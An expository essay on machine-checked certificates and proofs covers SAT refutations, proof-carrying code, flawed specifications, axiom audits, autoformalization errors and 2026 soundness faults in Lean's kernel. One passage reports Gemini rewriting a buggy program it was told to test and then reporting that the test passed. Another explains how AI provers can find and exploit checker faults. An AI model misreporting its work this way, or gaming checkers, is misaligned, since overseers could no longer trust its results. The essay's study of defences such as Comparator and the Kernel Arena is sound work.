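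A proof that no solution exists can be far larger than a solution. One example is the problem of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to n red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. The SAT encoding has one variable for each number and two clauses for each triple, one requiring a red number and the other a blue one. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek found that a colouring exists up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The colouring fits in less than a kilobyte, at one bit per number, while the refutation came to almost 200 terabytes, roughly 200 billion times as much. In 2017 Heule produced a larger refutation, for Schur number five. The numbers from 1 to 160 can be given five colours so that no a + b = c has all its numbers in one colour, but the numbers from 1 to 161 cannot. That refutation takes up two petabytes, and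 a checker with a machine-checked soundness proof accepted it.

A stronger proof system can sometimes make a refutation much shorter. For example, the pigeon problem has short refutations in systems that let the prover introduce new variables as abbreviations. Complexity theorists don't know whether some system gives every unsatisfiable set of clauses a reasonably short refutation, but most expect that none does.

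DRAT, the format of the 200-terabyte proof, allows steps that can act as such abbreviations. They may add a clause that does not follow from the others, provided the addition cannot turn a solvable problem into an unsolvable one. DRAT also lets the solver record which clauses it has deleted, so the checker can delete them too and save memory. But a DRAT file has no hints. In the example, it would list only the clause x and then the empty clause, and the checker would have to find that clauses 1 and 2 justify the first step. With millions of clauses, this search takes most of the checker's time and requires complex code.

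LRAT, a later format, adds the hints. Its files are larger, but a checker for it needs little more than the crossing-out described above. The solver doesn't have to supply the hints, because a separate program can read a DRAT file, search for them and write an LRAT file. Nobody needs to trust that program, since a wrong hint makes the step fail. Conversion can also shrink a proof. The 200-terabyte proof was published as a 68-gigabyte version, from which anyone can reconstruct the full proof by redoing part of the computation.

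Checkable refutations have made solvers useful to people who would not otherwise trust a solver. According to *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021), these refutations let proof assistants hand subproblems to outside SAT solvers.

### Logging only what the conclusion needs

Sometimes a search needs its own form of certificate. A sorting network sorts a list by a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which looks at two positions and swaps their values if they are out of order. For nine inputs, 25 comparators are enough. One could in principle show that 24 are not enough by testing all of the roughly 2.25 × 10^37 possible networks of that size.

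*Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp, 2015) describes how the two and their colleagues avoided most of that work. Their program builds partial networks one comparator at a time. It discards a partial network B if it finds another, A, of the same size that is at least as good, meaning that after some relabelling of the positions, every output of A is also a possible output of B. Any comparators that would complete B then have relabelled counterparts that complete A. The program had to look for a relabelling billions of times, often without success, and each search could mean trying all 362,880 permutations of nine positions. The run took more than ten years of computing time, or about a month on a cluster running 288 threads.

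The log records only the successes, each as two networks and a relabelling. Failures don't affect the conclusion, because a network that the program fails to discard stays on the list and only adds to the running time. The log still came to nearly 70 million entries and 27 gigabytes. A separate program replayed the whole proof from it in just over six hours, without searching.

That first checker did not test whether each logged relabelling used every position exactly once, as a valid one must. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp then wrote a new checker in Coq that adds this test and skips any entry that fails it. They proved that its conclusions are correct whatever the log contains. At first, the new checker took about a day to check the corresponding result for eight inputs, which had 1.6 million entries, and they estimated that nine inputs would take 20 years. After making it faster, they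 checked nine inputs as well.

### Recomputing inside the kernel

In other calculations, there is nothing useful to log. Mian and Siddique (2026), in *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14*, study powerful numbers, such as 8 = 2³ and 9 = 3², in which every prime factor appears at least twice. Erdős, and independently Mollin and Walsh, conjectured that no three consecutive integers are all powerful.

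A number that leaves remainder 2 on division by 4 is not powerful, because 2 divides it only once. If three consecutive powerful numbers began with an even number, the first or the last would leave that remainder, so any such triple begins with an odd number. It is therefore enough to list the odd powerful numbers and look for two that differ by 2. Below 10^14 there are seven such pairs, starting with 25 and 27, and in each case the number in between is not powerful. (Between 25 and 27 it is 26 = 2 × 13.)

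The hard part is certifying that the list leaves nothing out. Mian and Siddique proved once in Lean that their listing procedure finds every odd powerful number in any interval. They then split the range up to 10^14 into 3,204 intervals. The certificate for each interval contains little more than its endpoints, the expected length of the list and the expected pairs. Lean's kernel runs the procedure and compares the results with the expected values. Checking these certificates took about 30 hours of processor time, or about 46 hours including another 320 certificates for an earlier proof up to 10^12.

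The work had to be split because the kernel used too much memory. As one calculation, the check took 12.6 seconds up to 10^8 but hit a memory limit at 10^9. The kernel also spent most of its time repeating the same tests in different intervals. Doing those tests once and storing the results in a table, which the kernel also checked, made the calculation almost 24 times faster.

Mian and Siddique ruled out having Lean run the procedure as compiled machine code, which would have been much faster, because it would have added the compiler to the trusted computing base. This choice greatly limited the range of their search. An earlier search by an uncertified, undocumented program covered every number below 10^22, a hundred million times as far. Mian and Siddique present their result as a gain in reliability rather than range, which seems right, since neither search can settle a conjecture about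 all numbers.

The sorting-network log saves so much time because relabellings are hard to find but easy to check. Listing powerful numbers involves no similarly hard-to-find results that a certificate could record, so a detailed log would probably take about as long to check as the list takes to produce. In both cases, a theorem proved in advance shows that the calculation settles the question.

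### When the result is a program

The result that needs checking may itself be a program. Someone who downloads software from a stranger wants to know that it won't read or overwrite memory it shouldn't access. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the supplier send a proof of the program's safety along with it. They tested this on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic inside an operating system's kernel (its core, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). Checking the proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and was done only once, after which the filters ran at full speed with no run-time safety checks.

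In *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997), the consumer of the code first publishes a safety policy, a formal description of what a program may do. The producer writes the program and proves that it follows the policy. From the program, the consumer's software then computes a formula, the verification condition, whose truth guarantees that the program is safe. It checks that the producer's proof proves this formula. Because the consumer computes the formula, the producer cannot substitute an easier one. If somebody alters the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program is also safe.

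Necula's main example is an assembly-language function that adds up the numbers in a list. The producer has to find a statement that holds each time the program's loop begins, which can be hard. Here the statement is that one register contains a list and another an integer. One part of the formula covers the moment before the first pass, when the running total is 0. It requires that if the first register contains a list, then it contains a list and 0 is an integer, which is trivial to prove. Another part covers a single pass through the loop and requires each instruction that reads memory to use an address the program may read.

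The policy in this example requires the result to be an integer but not the correct sum, so a function that always returned 0 would pass. Proof-carrying code therefore suits consumers who want protection from a program more than assurance that it does its job. The procedure does not depend on who wrote the program, so it could apply equally to code written by an AI model.

The consumer has to trust more than the proof checker. *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* (Wu, Appel and Stump, 2003) reports that about 26,000 lines of code needed to be correct in a later version of Necula's system, and 23,000 of them were in the program that computes the verification condition. The system also took its typing rules as axioms, and other researchers found that one of those rules was unsound.

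Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, tried to make the trusted part as small as possible. They dropped the program that computes the verification condition and had the producer prove safety directly from a formal description of the processor, a Sparc chip. This brought the trusted part down to 2,668 lines. The checker itself takes up 803 of them and is written in C without outside libraries, in case the libraries had bugs. The other 1,865 lines, more than two-thirds of what the consumer must trust, state the theorem. They contain the axioms and the definitions needed to say what "safe" means, mostly descriptions of what each machine instruction does.

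The small checker needed very large proofs. Wu, Appel and colleagues then found a compromise. The producer first sends checking rules with a proof that they are sound, and the consumer checks that proof once. After that, each program needs only hints on how to apply the rules.

| System | Lines to trust | Evidence sent with each program |
|---|---|---|
| Necula's later system | about 26,000 | about 1/8 the size of the program |
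| Appel and colleagues | 2,668 | up to about 1,000 times the size of the program |
| Wu and colleagues | about 3,000 | about 30 symbols per machine instruction |

The figure of 1/8 is somewhat low, as Wu and colleagues point out, because it leaves out a separate file of type information that Necula's system also sends. They add that in principle the evidence could shrink to a single bit indicating that a proof exists, but the checker would then have to do the whole search itself, with no limit on how long it might take.

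### One certificate per answer, or one proof for the program

One can also prove once that the program gives the right answer for every input, so that its users need no certificates. Between 2011 and 2014, Mehlhorn and several collaborators proved some of LEDA's checkers correct, and then considered doing the same for the matching program itself. According to Abdulaziz and colleagues, the program has only 330 lines, but the written explanation of why it works runs to more than 20 pages. Based on the effort the checkers had taken, Mehlhorn's team estimated that a formal proof would need several person-years, and gave up the attempt. Abdulaziz later worked on a proof of the underlying algorithm in Isabelle, which was largely finished by 2019.

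A proof about a program also has to be redone when the program changes, so it suits a SAT solver poorly if its developers keep adding techniques. With certificates, they can change the solver freely as long as its output still passes the check. But a user whose certificate fails has no answer, perhaps after months of computing. Large results can combine the two approaches, as Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp did when they proved a theorem about their pruning method and then applied it to a log they did not trust.

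Some algorithms are hard to adapt to produce certificates. A Monte Carlo algorithm makes random choices and gives the right answer with some probability, say 3/4. McConnell and colleagues point out that if such an algorithm could also produce certificates quickly enough, for a checker that never errs, one could run it repeatedly until a certificate passed. This would take fewer than two runs on average, and the answer would always be right. So if every known fast algorithm for a problem sometimes errs, finding good certificates would mean finding a better algorithm, one that is always right.

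One can also let the checker err occasionally. A schoolroom test for multiplication repeatedly adds up the digits of each number until one digit is left. For Cole's two factors of 2^67 − 1 the results are 1 and 1, so the product should also give 1, and it does. The test needs no certificate, but about one wrong product in nine would pass. Adding digits amounts to taking the remainder on division by 9. If the checker instead divides by a prime it picks at random from a large enough range, the chance of accepting a wrong product can be made as small as the user likes. Such a checker is not strictly sound, but its user knows how likely it is to be wrong.

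## Making sure the checked statement is the intended one

A checker can verify that a certificate proves a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its reader thinks it means. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) separates these two questions. A program can check whether a file contains a correct derivation in a given logic, because that is a formal question. Which theorem the derivation proves is an informal question. Someone has to compare the formal statement with an idea or a sentence in ordinary language, and a program has no formal version of that idea to work with.

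According to Pollack, the reader needs to check only the assumptions, the statement and the definitions it depends on, directly or indirectly. Lemmas and definitions that occur only inside the proof don't matter, because the checker makes sure that the proof uses them as the logic allows. He concludes that this work is no harder than the same part of reading an ordinary paper, which seems slightly too optimistic. If a paper omits the condition that a number is positive, an experienced reader supplies it without noticing, but a checker takes the statement exactly as written.

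### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a customer orders a program that sorts lists of whole numbers and specifies that every output must be in order, meaning that no number comes directly before a smaller one. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. The proof takes one line, and a sound checker will accept it.

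The customer can add conditions, but some of them leave room for other wrong programs. If the input is 3, 1, 1, the correct output is 1, 1, 3, and these outputs would pass:

| Requirement | Output that passes |
|---|---|
| In order | the empty list |
| In order, and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, as long as the input, and with the same values | 1, 3, 3 |
| In order, and a rearrangement of the input | only 1, 1, 3 |

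A rearrangement contains each value exactly as often as the input does. Only one rearrangement is in order, because it must list every copy of the smallest value, then every copy of the next smallest, and so on. The last specification therefore allows only one output for each input.

A specification that requires the output to be the input rearranged in order still sets no limit on running time. A program could try every rearrangement until it found one in order, which for 20 different numbers might take more than 10^18 attempts. Some verification methods prove only that the output is right if the program finishes, so a program that runs forever satisfies any specification they check. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an unnoticed assumption of termination as one way to end up with a nearly useless proof.

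A good specification can also be checked against the wrong program. The same post describes an experiment in which its writers asked an early version of Google's Gemini model to test a sorting program with a deliberate bug. Gemini instead rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported that the test had passed.

### How statements go wrong

A statement that omits a condition from its conclusion, as in the sorting example, is weaker than intended. Omitting a hypothesis often makes a statement false and therefore unprovable, as in the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allowed zeros.

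Contradictory hypotheses are harder to notice. If x is a real number between 0 and 1, then x² is smaller than x. Suppose an author states this in Lean but declares x to be a natural number. No natural number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the hypotheses contradict each other and anything follows from them. The checker would accept the theorem, and it would also accept that x² is larger than x. The contradiction may also come from assumptions the author declared earlier in the file, outside the theorem. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a thread on the Lean community's chat, mentions this among the simple ways an AI-written proof can look more convincing than it is.

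A familiar symbol may have an unfamiliar definition. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, because the result must also be a natural number. So 2 − 3 = 0, which proves the statement "there are two different numbers a and b with a − b = 0". The convention is convenient and doesn't make the logic unsound, but a reader who doesn't know it will misread the theorem.

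Finally, the statement shown on screen may differ from the one that was checked. People read text, but the checker works on a tree-shaped data structure, so readers rely on the code that translates between the two. Pollack remarks that discussions of LCF systems often overlook this code and treat the kernel as the only critical part. He proposes an official notation, simple enough to explain formally, that every such system can both read and print.

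Wiedijk's *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012) turned this worry into a test. As Kubota summarizes it in a mailing-list post, a system is Pollack-consistent if it can correctly read back the formulas it prints. Wiedijk tried the test on HOL Light, Isabelle and other systems, and Mark Adams designed the prover HOL Zero to avoid the problem. Lean's ordinary display fails in a mild way. It prints the theorem that one half is not zero, for real numbers, as `1 / 2 ≠ 0`. If someone pastes that text back in, Lean treats 1 and 2 as natural numbers, for which division rounds down, so the statement becomes false. A display option that shows each number's type removes the ambiguity.

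A system can pass the test and still display statements incorrectly. For example, a system that printed "true" as "false" and also read "false" as "true" would pass, but it would mislead every human reader.

### Listing the axioms

A proof may also depend on an assumption that its reader doesn't share. Proof assistants let users add axioms, and the kernel accepts them because it can't check whether they are true. An axiom audit lists every unproved assumption a theorem depends on, including those its lemmas depend on. In Lean, a single command prints the list.

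Koomullil (2026), in *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, accepts a Lean proof only if it passes the kernel and depends on no axioms beyond three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second, the axiom of choice, provides an element of any collection known to be non-empty. The third makes objects equal when one wants to treat them as the same, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4.

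The kernel check alone would not be enough, because Lean has a placeholder called `sorry` that stands for a missing proof. It lets people work on the parts of a theorem in any order. Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom that proves anything, so the kernel accepts a proof that contains it, but the audit reveals the gap.

Several AI developers have needed this second step. In Rute's thread, Niels Voss recalls that some of the proofs published in 2025 with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover for Lean, were invalid. The version of Lean in use had a bug, since fixed, that sometimes left the placeholder in a proof without a warning. An axiom audit would have caught it. The same year, the company Harmonic announced proofs of International Mathematical Olympiad problems that relied on running compiled code, which means trusting Lean's compiler. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, had to check those steps by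 hand and concluded that they were fine. Boris Alexeev, a mathematician who works with Harmonic's system, says in the thread that he had posted proofs of this kind without knowing it.

Rocq has a similar command, but a reply in *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* warns that the command can be unreliable when a development uses modules, and recommends the separate program coqchk.

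Someone still has to decide which axioms are acceptable. Rute wouldn't rule out an axiom that states an important earlier theorem too hard to formalize, but he thinks that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Even if "twice" is only a manner of speaking, such an axiom does seem to make a proof harder to trust, because the author may misstate the earlier theorem.

### Errors in formal mathematics

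Writing formal statements by hand is slow, so AI models now do much of this work, which is called autoformalization. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examines how faithful their translations are on miniF2F, a collection of 488 mathematics problems, mostly in the style of school competitions, stated in both English and Lean. The best translator had a reported accuracy of about 97 per cent on these problems, and Kimina Prover, a model that writes proofs, had proved 70.8 per cent of the formal statements. If errors in the two steps were unrelated, a system combining them should solve about 69 per cent. When the researchers compared the finished proofs with the original problems, only 34.8 per cent counted as solved.

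Published accuracy figures for models that translate problems into Lean can be too high. One reason is that developers often let another language model grade the translations, and that model may well misread a problem in the same way as the model that translated it. When people familiar with Lean reviewed the output of five translators, they found lower accuracy than the published figures.

The benchmark's own Lean statements were also unreliable. The researchers corrected more than 300 of them, over half. Some contained errors, and others were simpler than the original problem. For example, a competition might ask for the value of x, while the formal version asks for a proof that x is 7, which gives away the answer. The prover could therefore probably have solved fewer than 70.8 per cent of the original problems.

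A faithful translation can still state the wrong problem. Problem 124 on the website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems asks, roughly, whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of certain given numbers, using each power at most once. In late November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a Lean version of it within hours. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Alexeev, who had run the system, as believing that his Lean version was faithful to the conjecture on the website, and he appears to have been right. But Erdős had left out a key hypothesis in two of the three papers where he stated the problem, and Terence Tao pointed out that without it the problem follows from a known result, Brown's criterion.

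Brown's criterion is that if an increasing list of whole numbers starts with 1, and no number in it exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of different entries. The best-known case is the list 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Nobody had noticed that the criterion settled the published version of Problem 124 until a machine found a proof.

When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked the Lean community whether the result was a big deal, Kevin Buzzard replied that he wanted someone who cared about Erdős problems to confirm the statement before everyone got excited. Checking the statement first seems right whenever a supposedly hard problem suddenly has an easy proof. Many other entries in the collection are also flawed if taken literally, so an expert has to decide what each problem was meant to state.

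### Where bugs remain in verified software

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that run on several cooperating computers and came with machine-checked proofs. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, many of them serious enough to crash servers or do comparable damage.

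A study of formally verified distributed systems found bugs only at the boundary between the verified code and everything else. According to a passage from the study quoted in a mailing-list reply by Faria (2017), *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, the bugs were in the specification, in auxiliary tools and in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system. The researchers searched the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, for more than eight months and found no mistakes.

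A sound checker should produce roughly this pattern, because a proof rules out violations of the property it covers. The remaining bugs must be in unverified code or in the property itself. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, points out that a specification may be too weak or too strong. For instance, a bank's computer may send a payment request twice because the first reply got lost. If the specification doesn't require the server to carry out the request at most once, a server that pays twice still satisfies it.

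The study did not find the protocols of unverified systems similarly free of bugs. Jones (2017) objected in the same discussion that the fair comparison is with systems whose developers spent the same effort on other methods, such as testing. The study did not make that comparison, so although it is good evidence about where bugs are in verified systems, it doesn't show whether a manager with a fixed budget should pay for proofs.

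In April 2026 a programmer described a similar case. Testing lean-zip, a compression library written and verified in Lean, with automatically generated inputs had revealed two bugs. One let a malformed archive exhaust the computer's memory. It was in the code that reads archives, for which nobody had written a specification. The other, a write past the end of a block of memory, was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs. The proofs about compression were still correct.

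Programmers argued online about whether this counted as a bug in verified software. Some said it didn't, since the proofs covered only the library's source code. Others replied that users run the whole program, so an attack through the runtime still harms them. Both sides agreed on the facts, so the lesson is about how to announce such a result. A proof can support the claim that the decompressor returns the original data, but not the claim that the program has no bugs.

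When software controls physical equipment, the formal description of its surroundings, or world model, also limits what checking can establish. Pollack observes that this model can never be complete.

### What a model supplied and what the proof covers

Results that mix a language model's judgement with formal proof need the same care. Koomullil applies Lean to patents. A patent claim lists features, and in the basic case a product infringes the claim only if it has all of them. In his design, a machine-learning model reads the claim and the product's documentation and scores how well the product matches each feature, from 0 to 1. Lean combines the scores into a percentage, called coverage, and the kernel checks a certificate for the calculation.

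| Part of the analysis | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Division of the claim into features, and the score for each | The model's judgement, unchecked |
| No circular dependencies among the features | Kernel-checked proof |
| Coverage lies between 0 and 100 | Kernel-checked proof |
| Coverage equals the weighted average in its definition | Kernel-checked proof |
| General theorems about how scores combine | Mostly arguments on paper |

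Suppose a claim has three equally important features that don't depend on one another, and the model gives them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The average is 0.6, so the certificate confirms coverage of 60 per cent. If the model misread a data sheet and the third score should have been 0.9, the certificate is still valid even though the true coverage is about 87 per cent. Koomullil compares his system to a verified calculator, which guarantees the arithmetic but relies on the user to enter the right figures. He tested it only on an invented claim for a memory module, so he had no court decision to compare the result with.

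An average may also be the wrong thing to calculate. In the basic case, a product that lacks one of three features doesn't infringe, however well it matches the other two, so an average of 60 per cent can't by itself establish whether the product infringes. The certificate would be valid whether or not an average was the right choice. Koomullil helpfully prints a table giving the status of each of his results, including those that no machine has checked, and others who publish partly verified work could usefully do the same.

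### Examining a statement before accepting its proof

Definitions are easiest to trust when many people already use them. Mathematicians have proved thousands of theorems from the basic definitions in Mathlib, and a wrong definition would probably have made some of those proofs fail. Pollack imagined that people would one day state all new conjectures in terms of accepted formal definitions, so that the gap between formal and informal would need closing only once, at the foundations. Mathlib has partly achieved this. Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems that Google DeepMind maintains in Lean, had more than 4,000 lines of supplementary material still to be added to Mathlib in December 2025, according to Joseph Myers in Rute's thread.

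Any new definition needs a few lemmas to show that it behaves as intended. For "in order", one could prove that the list 1, 1, 3 is in order and that 3, 1, 1 is not. One could also write a second definition, that every number is at most as large as all the numbers after it, and prove that the two are equivalent. If a mistake had changed the meaning of one definition, the equivalence could not be proved. For a theorem with hypotheses, it is worth proving that at least one object satisfies them all. This would have exposed the theorem about a natural number between 0 and 1, since no such number exists.

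Another test is to check the formal statement against known cases. Fermat's Last Theorem fails for the exponent 2, since 3² + 4² = 5², so if a formal version could still be proved after changing "at least 3" to "at least 2", something would be wrong with it. Small and extreme values, such as zero, are also worth testing. If the statement concerns an existing program, one can run the program and its formal model on the same inputs and compare the results. The LessWrong post describes doing this for GossipSub, a protocol for passing messages between computers, using a version in the programming language Go and a model in the prover ACL2s.

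After the axiom audit, people other than the author should read the statement, ideally before anyone starts looking for a proof. Rute recommends giving each open problem a file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank, so that everyone tries to prove the same statement and a tool such as Comparator can confirm that a submission proves it. One commenter on the LessWrong post writes the main statements with as little AI help as possible, reasoning that human mistakes are at least random.

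Alexeev considers misstated theorems the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. How much scrutiny a statement gets depends largely on how famous it is. Many people have read the Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis. Timothy Chow, another mathematician in the thread, thinks an ordinary lemma in a preprint is much harder to deal with, because the average referee can't easily tell whether the Lean theorem matches the one in the text. Elliot Glazer would like to give such referees clear instructions, but doubts that there is any better advice for now than to consult a Lean expert.

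## Checking proofs when the checker may have faults

Once a reader has settled what a statement means and which axioms its proof may use, trust in the result depends on the checker rejecting every invalid proof. People who write proofs by hand rarely test this, because they submit arguments they believe are valid and the checker catches their mistakes. A fault triggered only by an unusual combination of features may therefore go unnoticed for years.

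Trying millions of proofs and keeping whatever the checker accepts makes an AI system much more likely to find a fault in the checker. Suppose a system submits a million flawed proofs and 20 correct ones for famous open problems, and the checker wrongly accepts one flawed proof in 10,000. It then accepts 100 flawed proofs and 20 correct ones, so five acceptances in six are wrong, although the checker judged 99.99 per cent of the proofs correctly. These numbers are invented, but the share of wrong acceptances does rise as problems get harder, because correct proofs become rarer while the fault remains. A system that learns from accepted proofs will also return to a fault once it has found one.

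Evidence that a checker is sound has to come from invalid proofs that it rejects. Running it on a large library such as Mathlib isn't enough. The proofs there are presumably valid, so a program that accepted every file would also pass.

### Faults found in 2026

The usual way to demonstrate a soundness fault is to get the checker to accept a proof of False, a statement that no consistent logic can prove. A checker that accepts such a proof can be made to accept any statement. In March 2026 Tristan Stérin reported seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. He cautioned that the comparison was uneven, and his caution was justified, because people found several faults in Lean's kernel over the next six months.

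Patrick Hulin found a fault in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. The kernel had not checked opaque declarations, which are definitions whose values later proofs cannot unfold, for free variables. A free variable is one that nothing in the expression introduces, such as f, g or a in g(f(a)) without the opening "take f, g and a". The kernel already rejected free variables in ordinary definitions and theorems, and the fix extended that check to opaque declarations. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only hostile code running in the same process as the kernel could use the fault, and such code already had more direct ways to cheat.

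The next fault was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture claims that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and the file contained no `sorry`. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers pushed a fix within an hour, according to the official postmortem that skybrian quotes, and released it the same day.

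The missing check concerned nested types, such as a tree that holds lists of trees. For these, the kernel works with a specialized copy of the outer type, which in this example is the list type. If none of the outer type's constructors uses a particular parameter, that parameter disappears from the copy, so the kernel never checked the argument supplied for it. The kernel now checks those arguments directly. Lean's ordinary front end had always checked them, so people writing normal Lean code would not have encountered the fault.

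Kumar's file also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, a separate checker for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda checked the arguments that Lean's kernel skipped, but because of an unrelated fault, it did not verify the type named in a projection. A projection takes one component out of a structured value, such as the first number of a pair. Jeremy Chen had reported this fault, and nanoda's repair came out a week before the report of the Lean fault. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become strong enough to find such faults.

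The episode prompted a wider review of the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the notes for the 10 August release, lists five confirmed soundness faults, including the two from July. Two of the five could affect people who used Comparator, Lean's tool for checking untrusted proofs. One was the nested-type fault, and in the other the kernel did not detect that some types could be propositions. This matters because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal but must distinguish different pieces of data. Another repair made the kernel reject names that could clash with those it generates for its copies of nested types. On 20 August, CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, also added an entry for a Lean kernel fault, VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026).

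Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more faults, which he had found using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes the repairs, released on 14 September:

- The kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal and chained those results together. If A equalled B and B equalled C, it took A to equal C. But its equality test sometimes misses a true equality, so the answer for A and C could depend on the order of earlier questions. The kernel now remembers an answer only for the exact pair it tested.
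- When the kernel could not work out whether a type was a proposition, it carried on as if the type were data. It now rejects the term.
- Lean's runtime counts how many parts of a program are using each object in memory. That counter could overflow, after which the runtime might reuse memory that the kernel still needed. The runtime now stops counting at the limit and leaves the object alone.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits, whose researchers had been using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review, reported a fault outside Lean's kernel. It affected proofs that settle a calculation by running compiled code instead of using the kernel. For one low-level function that extracts pieces of text, the compiled code and the logical definition gave different answers in an extreme case, and nothing in Lean checked that the two agreed. This mismatch made it possible to derive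 a contradiction. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* illustrates the problem with a very short "proof" of the theorem. Lean's developers merged a repair for a memory problem about three hours after the report, and an outside contributor's fix for the mismatch followed five days later. An axiom audit would have exposed the false proof, because Lean adds an axiom whenever a proof relies on compiled code.

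### Accepting a proof from a stranger

Lean's manual recommends different checks depending on how much one trusts the source. Each check in this table also covers everything covered by the checks above it.

| Check | What it adds | What one still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Marks beside the theorem in the editor | Finds gaps in this proof and honest bugs in tactics | Library authors and their axioms |
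| Axiom audit | Finds gaps and extra axioms in earlier lemmas | Library authors' honesty |
| lean4checker, which replays stored proofs through the kernel | Finds theorems that code slipped past the kernel | That nobody tampered with the stored files or the meaning of the statement |
| Comparator with an independent checker | Resists deliberately hostile proofs | The statement file, the sandbox, and at least one checker |

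The first three checks can fail against a determined attacker because compiling a Lean file may run any code its author put in it. That code could change how Lean interprets the theorem, or take over the computer, after which further checks are meaningless, according to the Lean Language Reference. The recipient therefore has to decide, before opening the file, how to check it.

Comparator's procedure keeps the submitter's code away from everything that matters to the decision. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, describes it in detail:

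1. The recipient writes a challenge file containing the theorem with its proof left blank. A short configuration file names the theorem and the axioms a proof may use, normally Lean's three standard ones.
2. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do to the rest of the computer. The submission can read files but can write almost nowhere except the project's build folder.
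3. A separate program, also in a sandbox, converts the compiled result into a plain list of definitions, statements and proof terms. This export is data and can't run. Comparator avoids loading the compiled files themselves, because a maliciously damaged one could attack the program that reads it.
4. Comparator checks that the submitted theorem has the same statement as the one in the challenge, and that every definition the statement uses is the same too. A submission that quietly redefined "prime", for example, would fail here.
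5. It goes through the axioms that the proof depends on and rejects any that the recipient didn't permit. The proof from Trail of Bits would fail at this step.
6. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the recipient has switched this on, through nanoda as well.

If the recipient compiles the submission outside the sandbox before running Comparator, the challenge file may no longer be what the recipient wrote. The recipient must also trust the libraries that the challenge imports, and should not run Comparator from a privileged account.

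Lean's developers built Comparator with feedback from the organisers of the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems solve mathematics problems. In the Zulip Chat Archive in May 2025, Jason Rute had asked for a tool that might refuse some valid proofs but would never accept a wrong one. He wanted people to treat any wrong acceptance like a kernel bug. An earlier edition of the Lean Language Reference noted that Comparator used only the official kernel. The current edition recommends adding external checkers and lists "unaligned AI" among the high-risk cases that call for the full procedure, alongside proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes. It seems sensible to use the full procedure for any AI result that matters.

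Some challenges require the submitter to supply a definition as well as a proof, and Comparator can't fully check those. For example, a recipient might leave a blank for "true" or "false" and ask for a proof that a conjecture is equivalent to the answer. A submitter could fill the blank with the conjecture itself, which would make the proof trivial but still valid, so a person or another program has to read the answer. Challenges that require only a proof of a stated theorem don't have this problem.

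### Testing the checkers against each other

The Lean Kernel Arena runs checkers for Lean on a shared set of test files and publishes the results. On 28 November 2026 it listed 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program. Most are written in Rust or Lean, but there are also checkers in Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. The tests consist of 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject, 150 valid proofs that it should accept, and 30 corner cases for which either answer is allowed.

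The ranking sorts checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, and then by how long they take to check Mathlib. A checker may decline a test because it lacks some feature, and the arena also counts a crash or a timeout as declining. Declining does not count as a wrong answer, so an incomplete checker that accepts no invalid proofs can rank above a complete one that accepts a single invalid proof.

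Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof, and the worst accepted six. Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers answered all 247 scored tests correctly. The test `nested-unused-param` seems to cover the fault behind the Collatz disproof, and at least one entry got it wrong. But anyone can download the tests and fit a program to them, so a perfect score shows that a checker avoids mistakes somebody has already thought of, which is useful but weaker than soundness.

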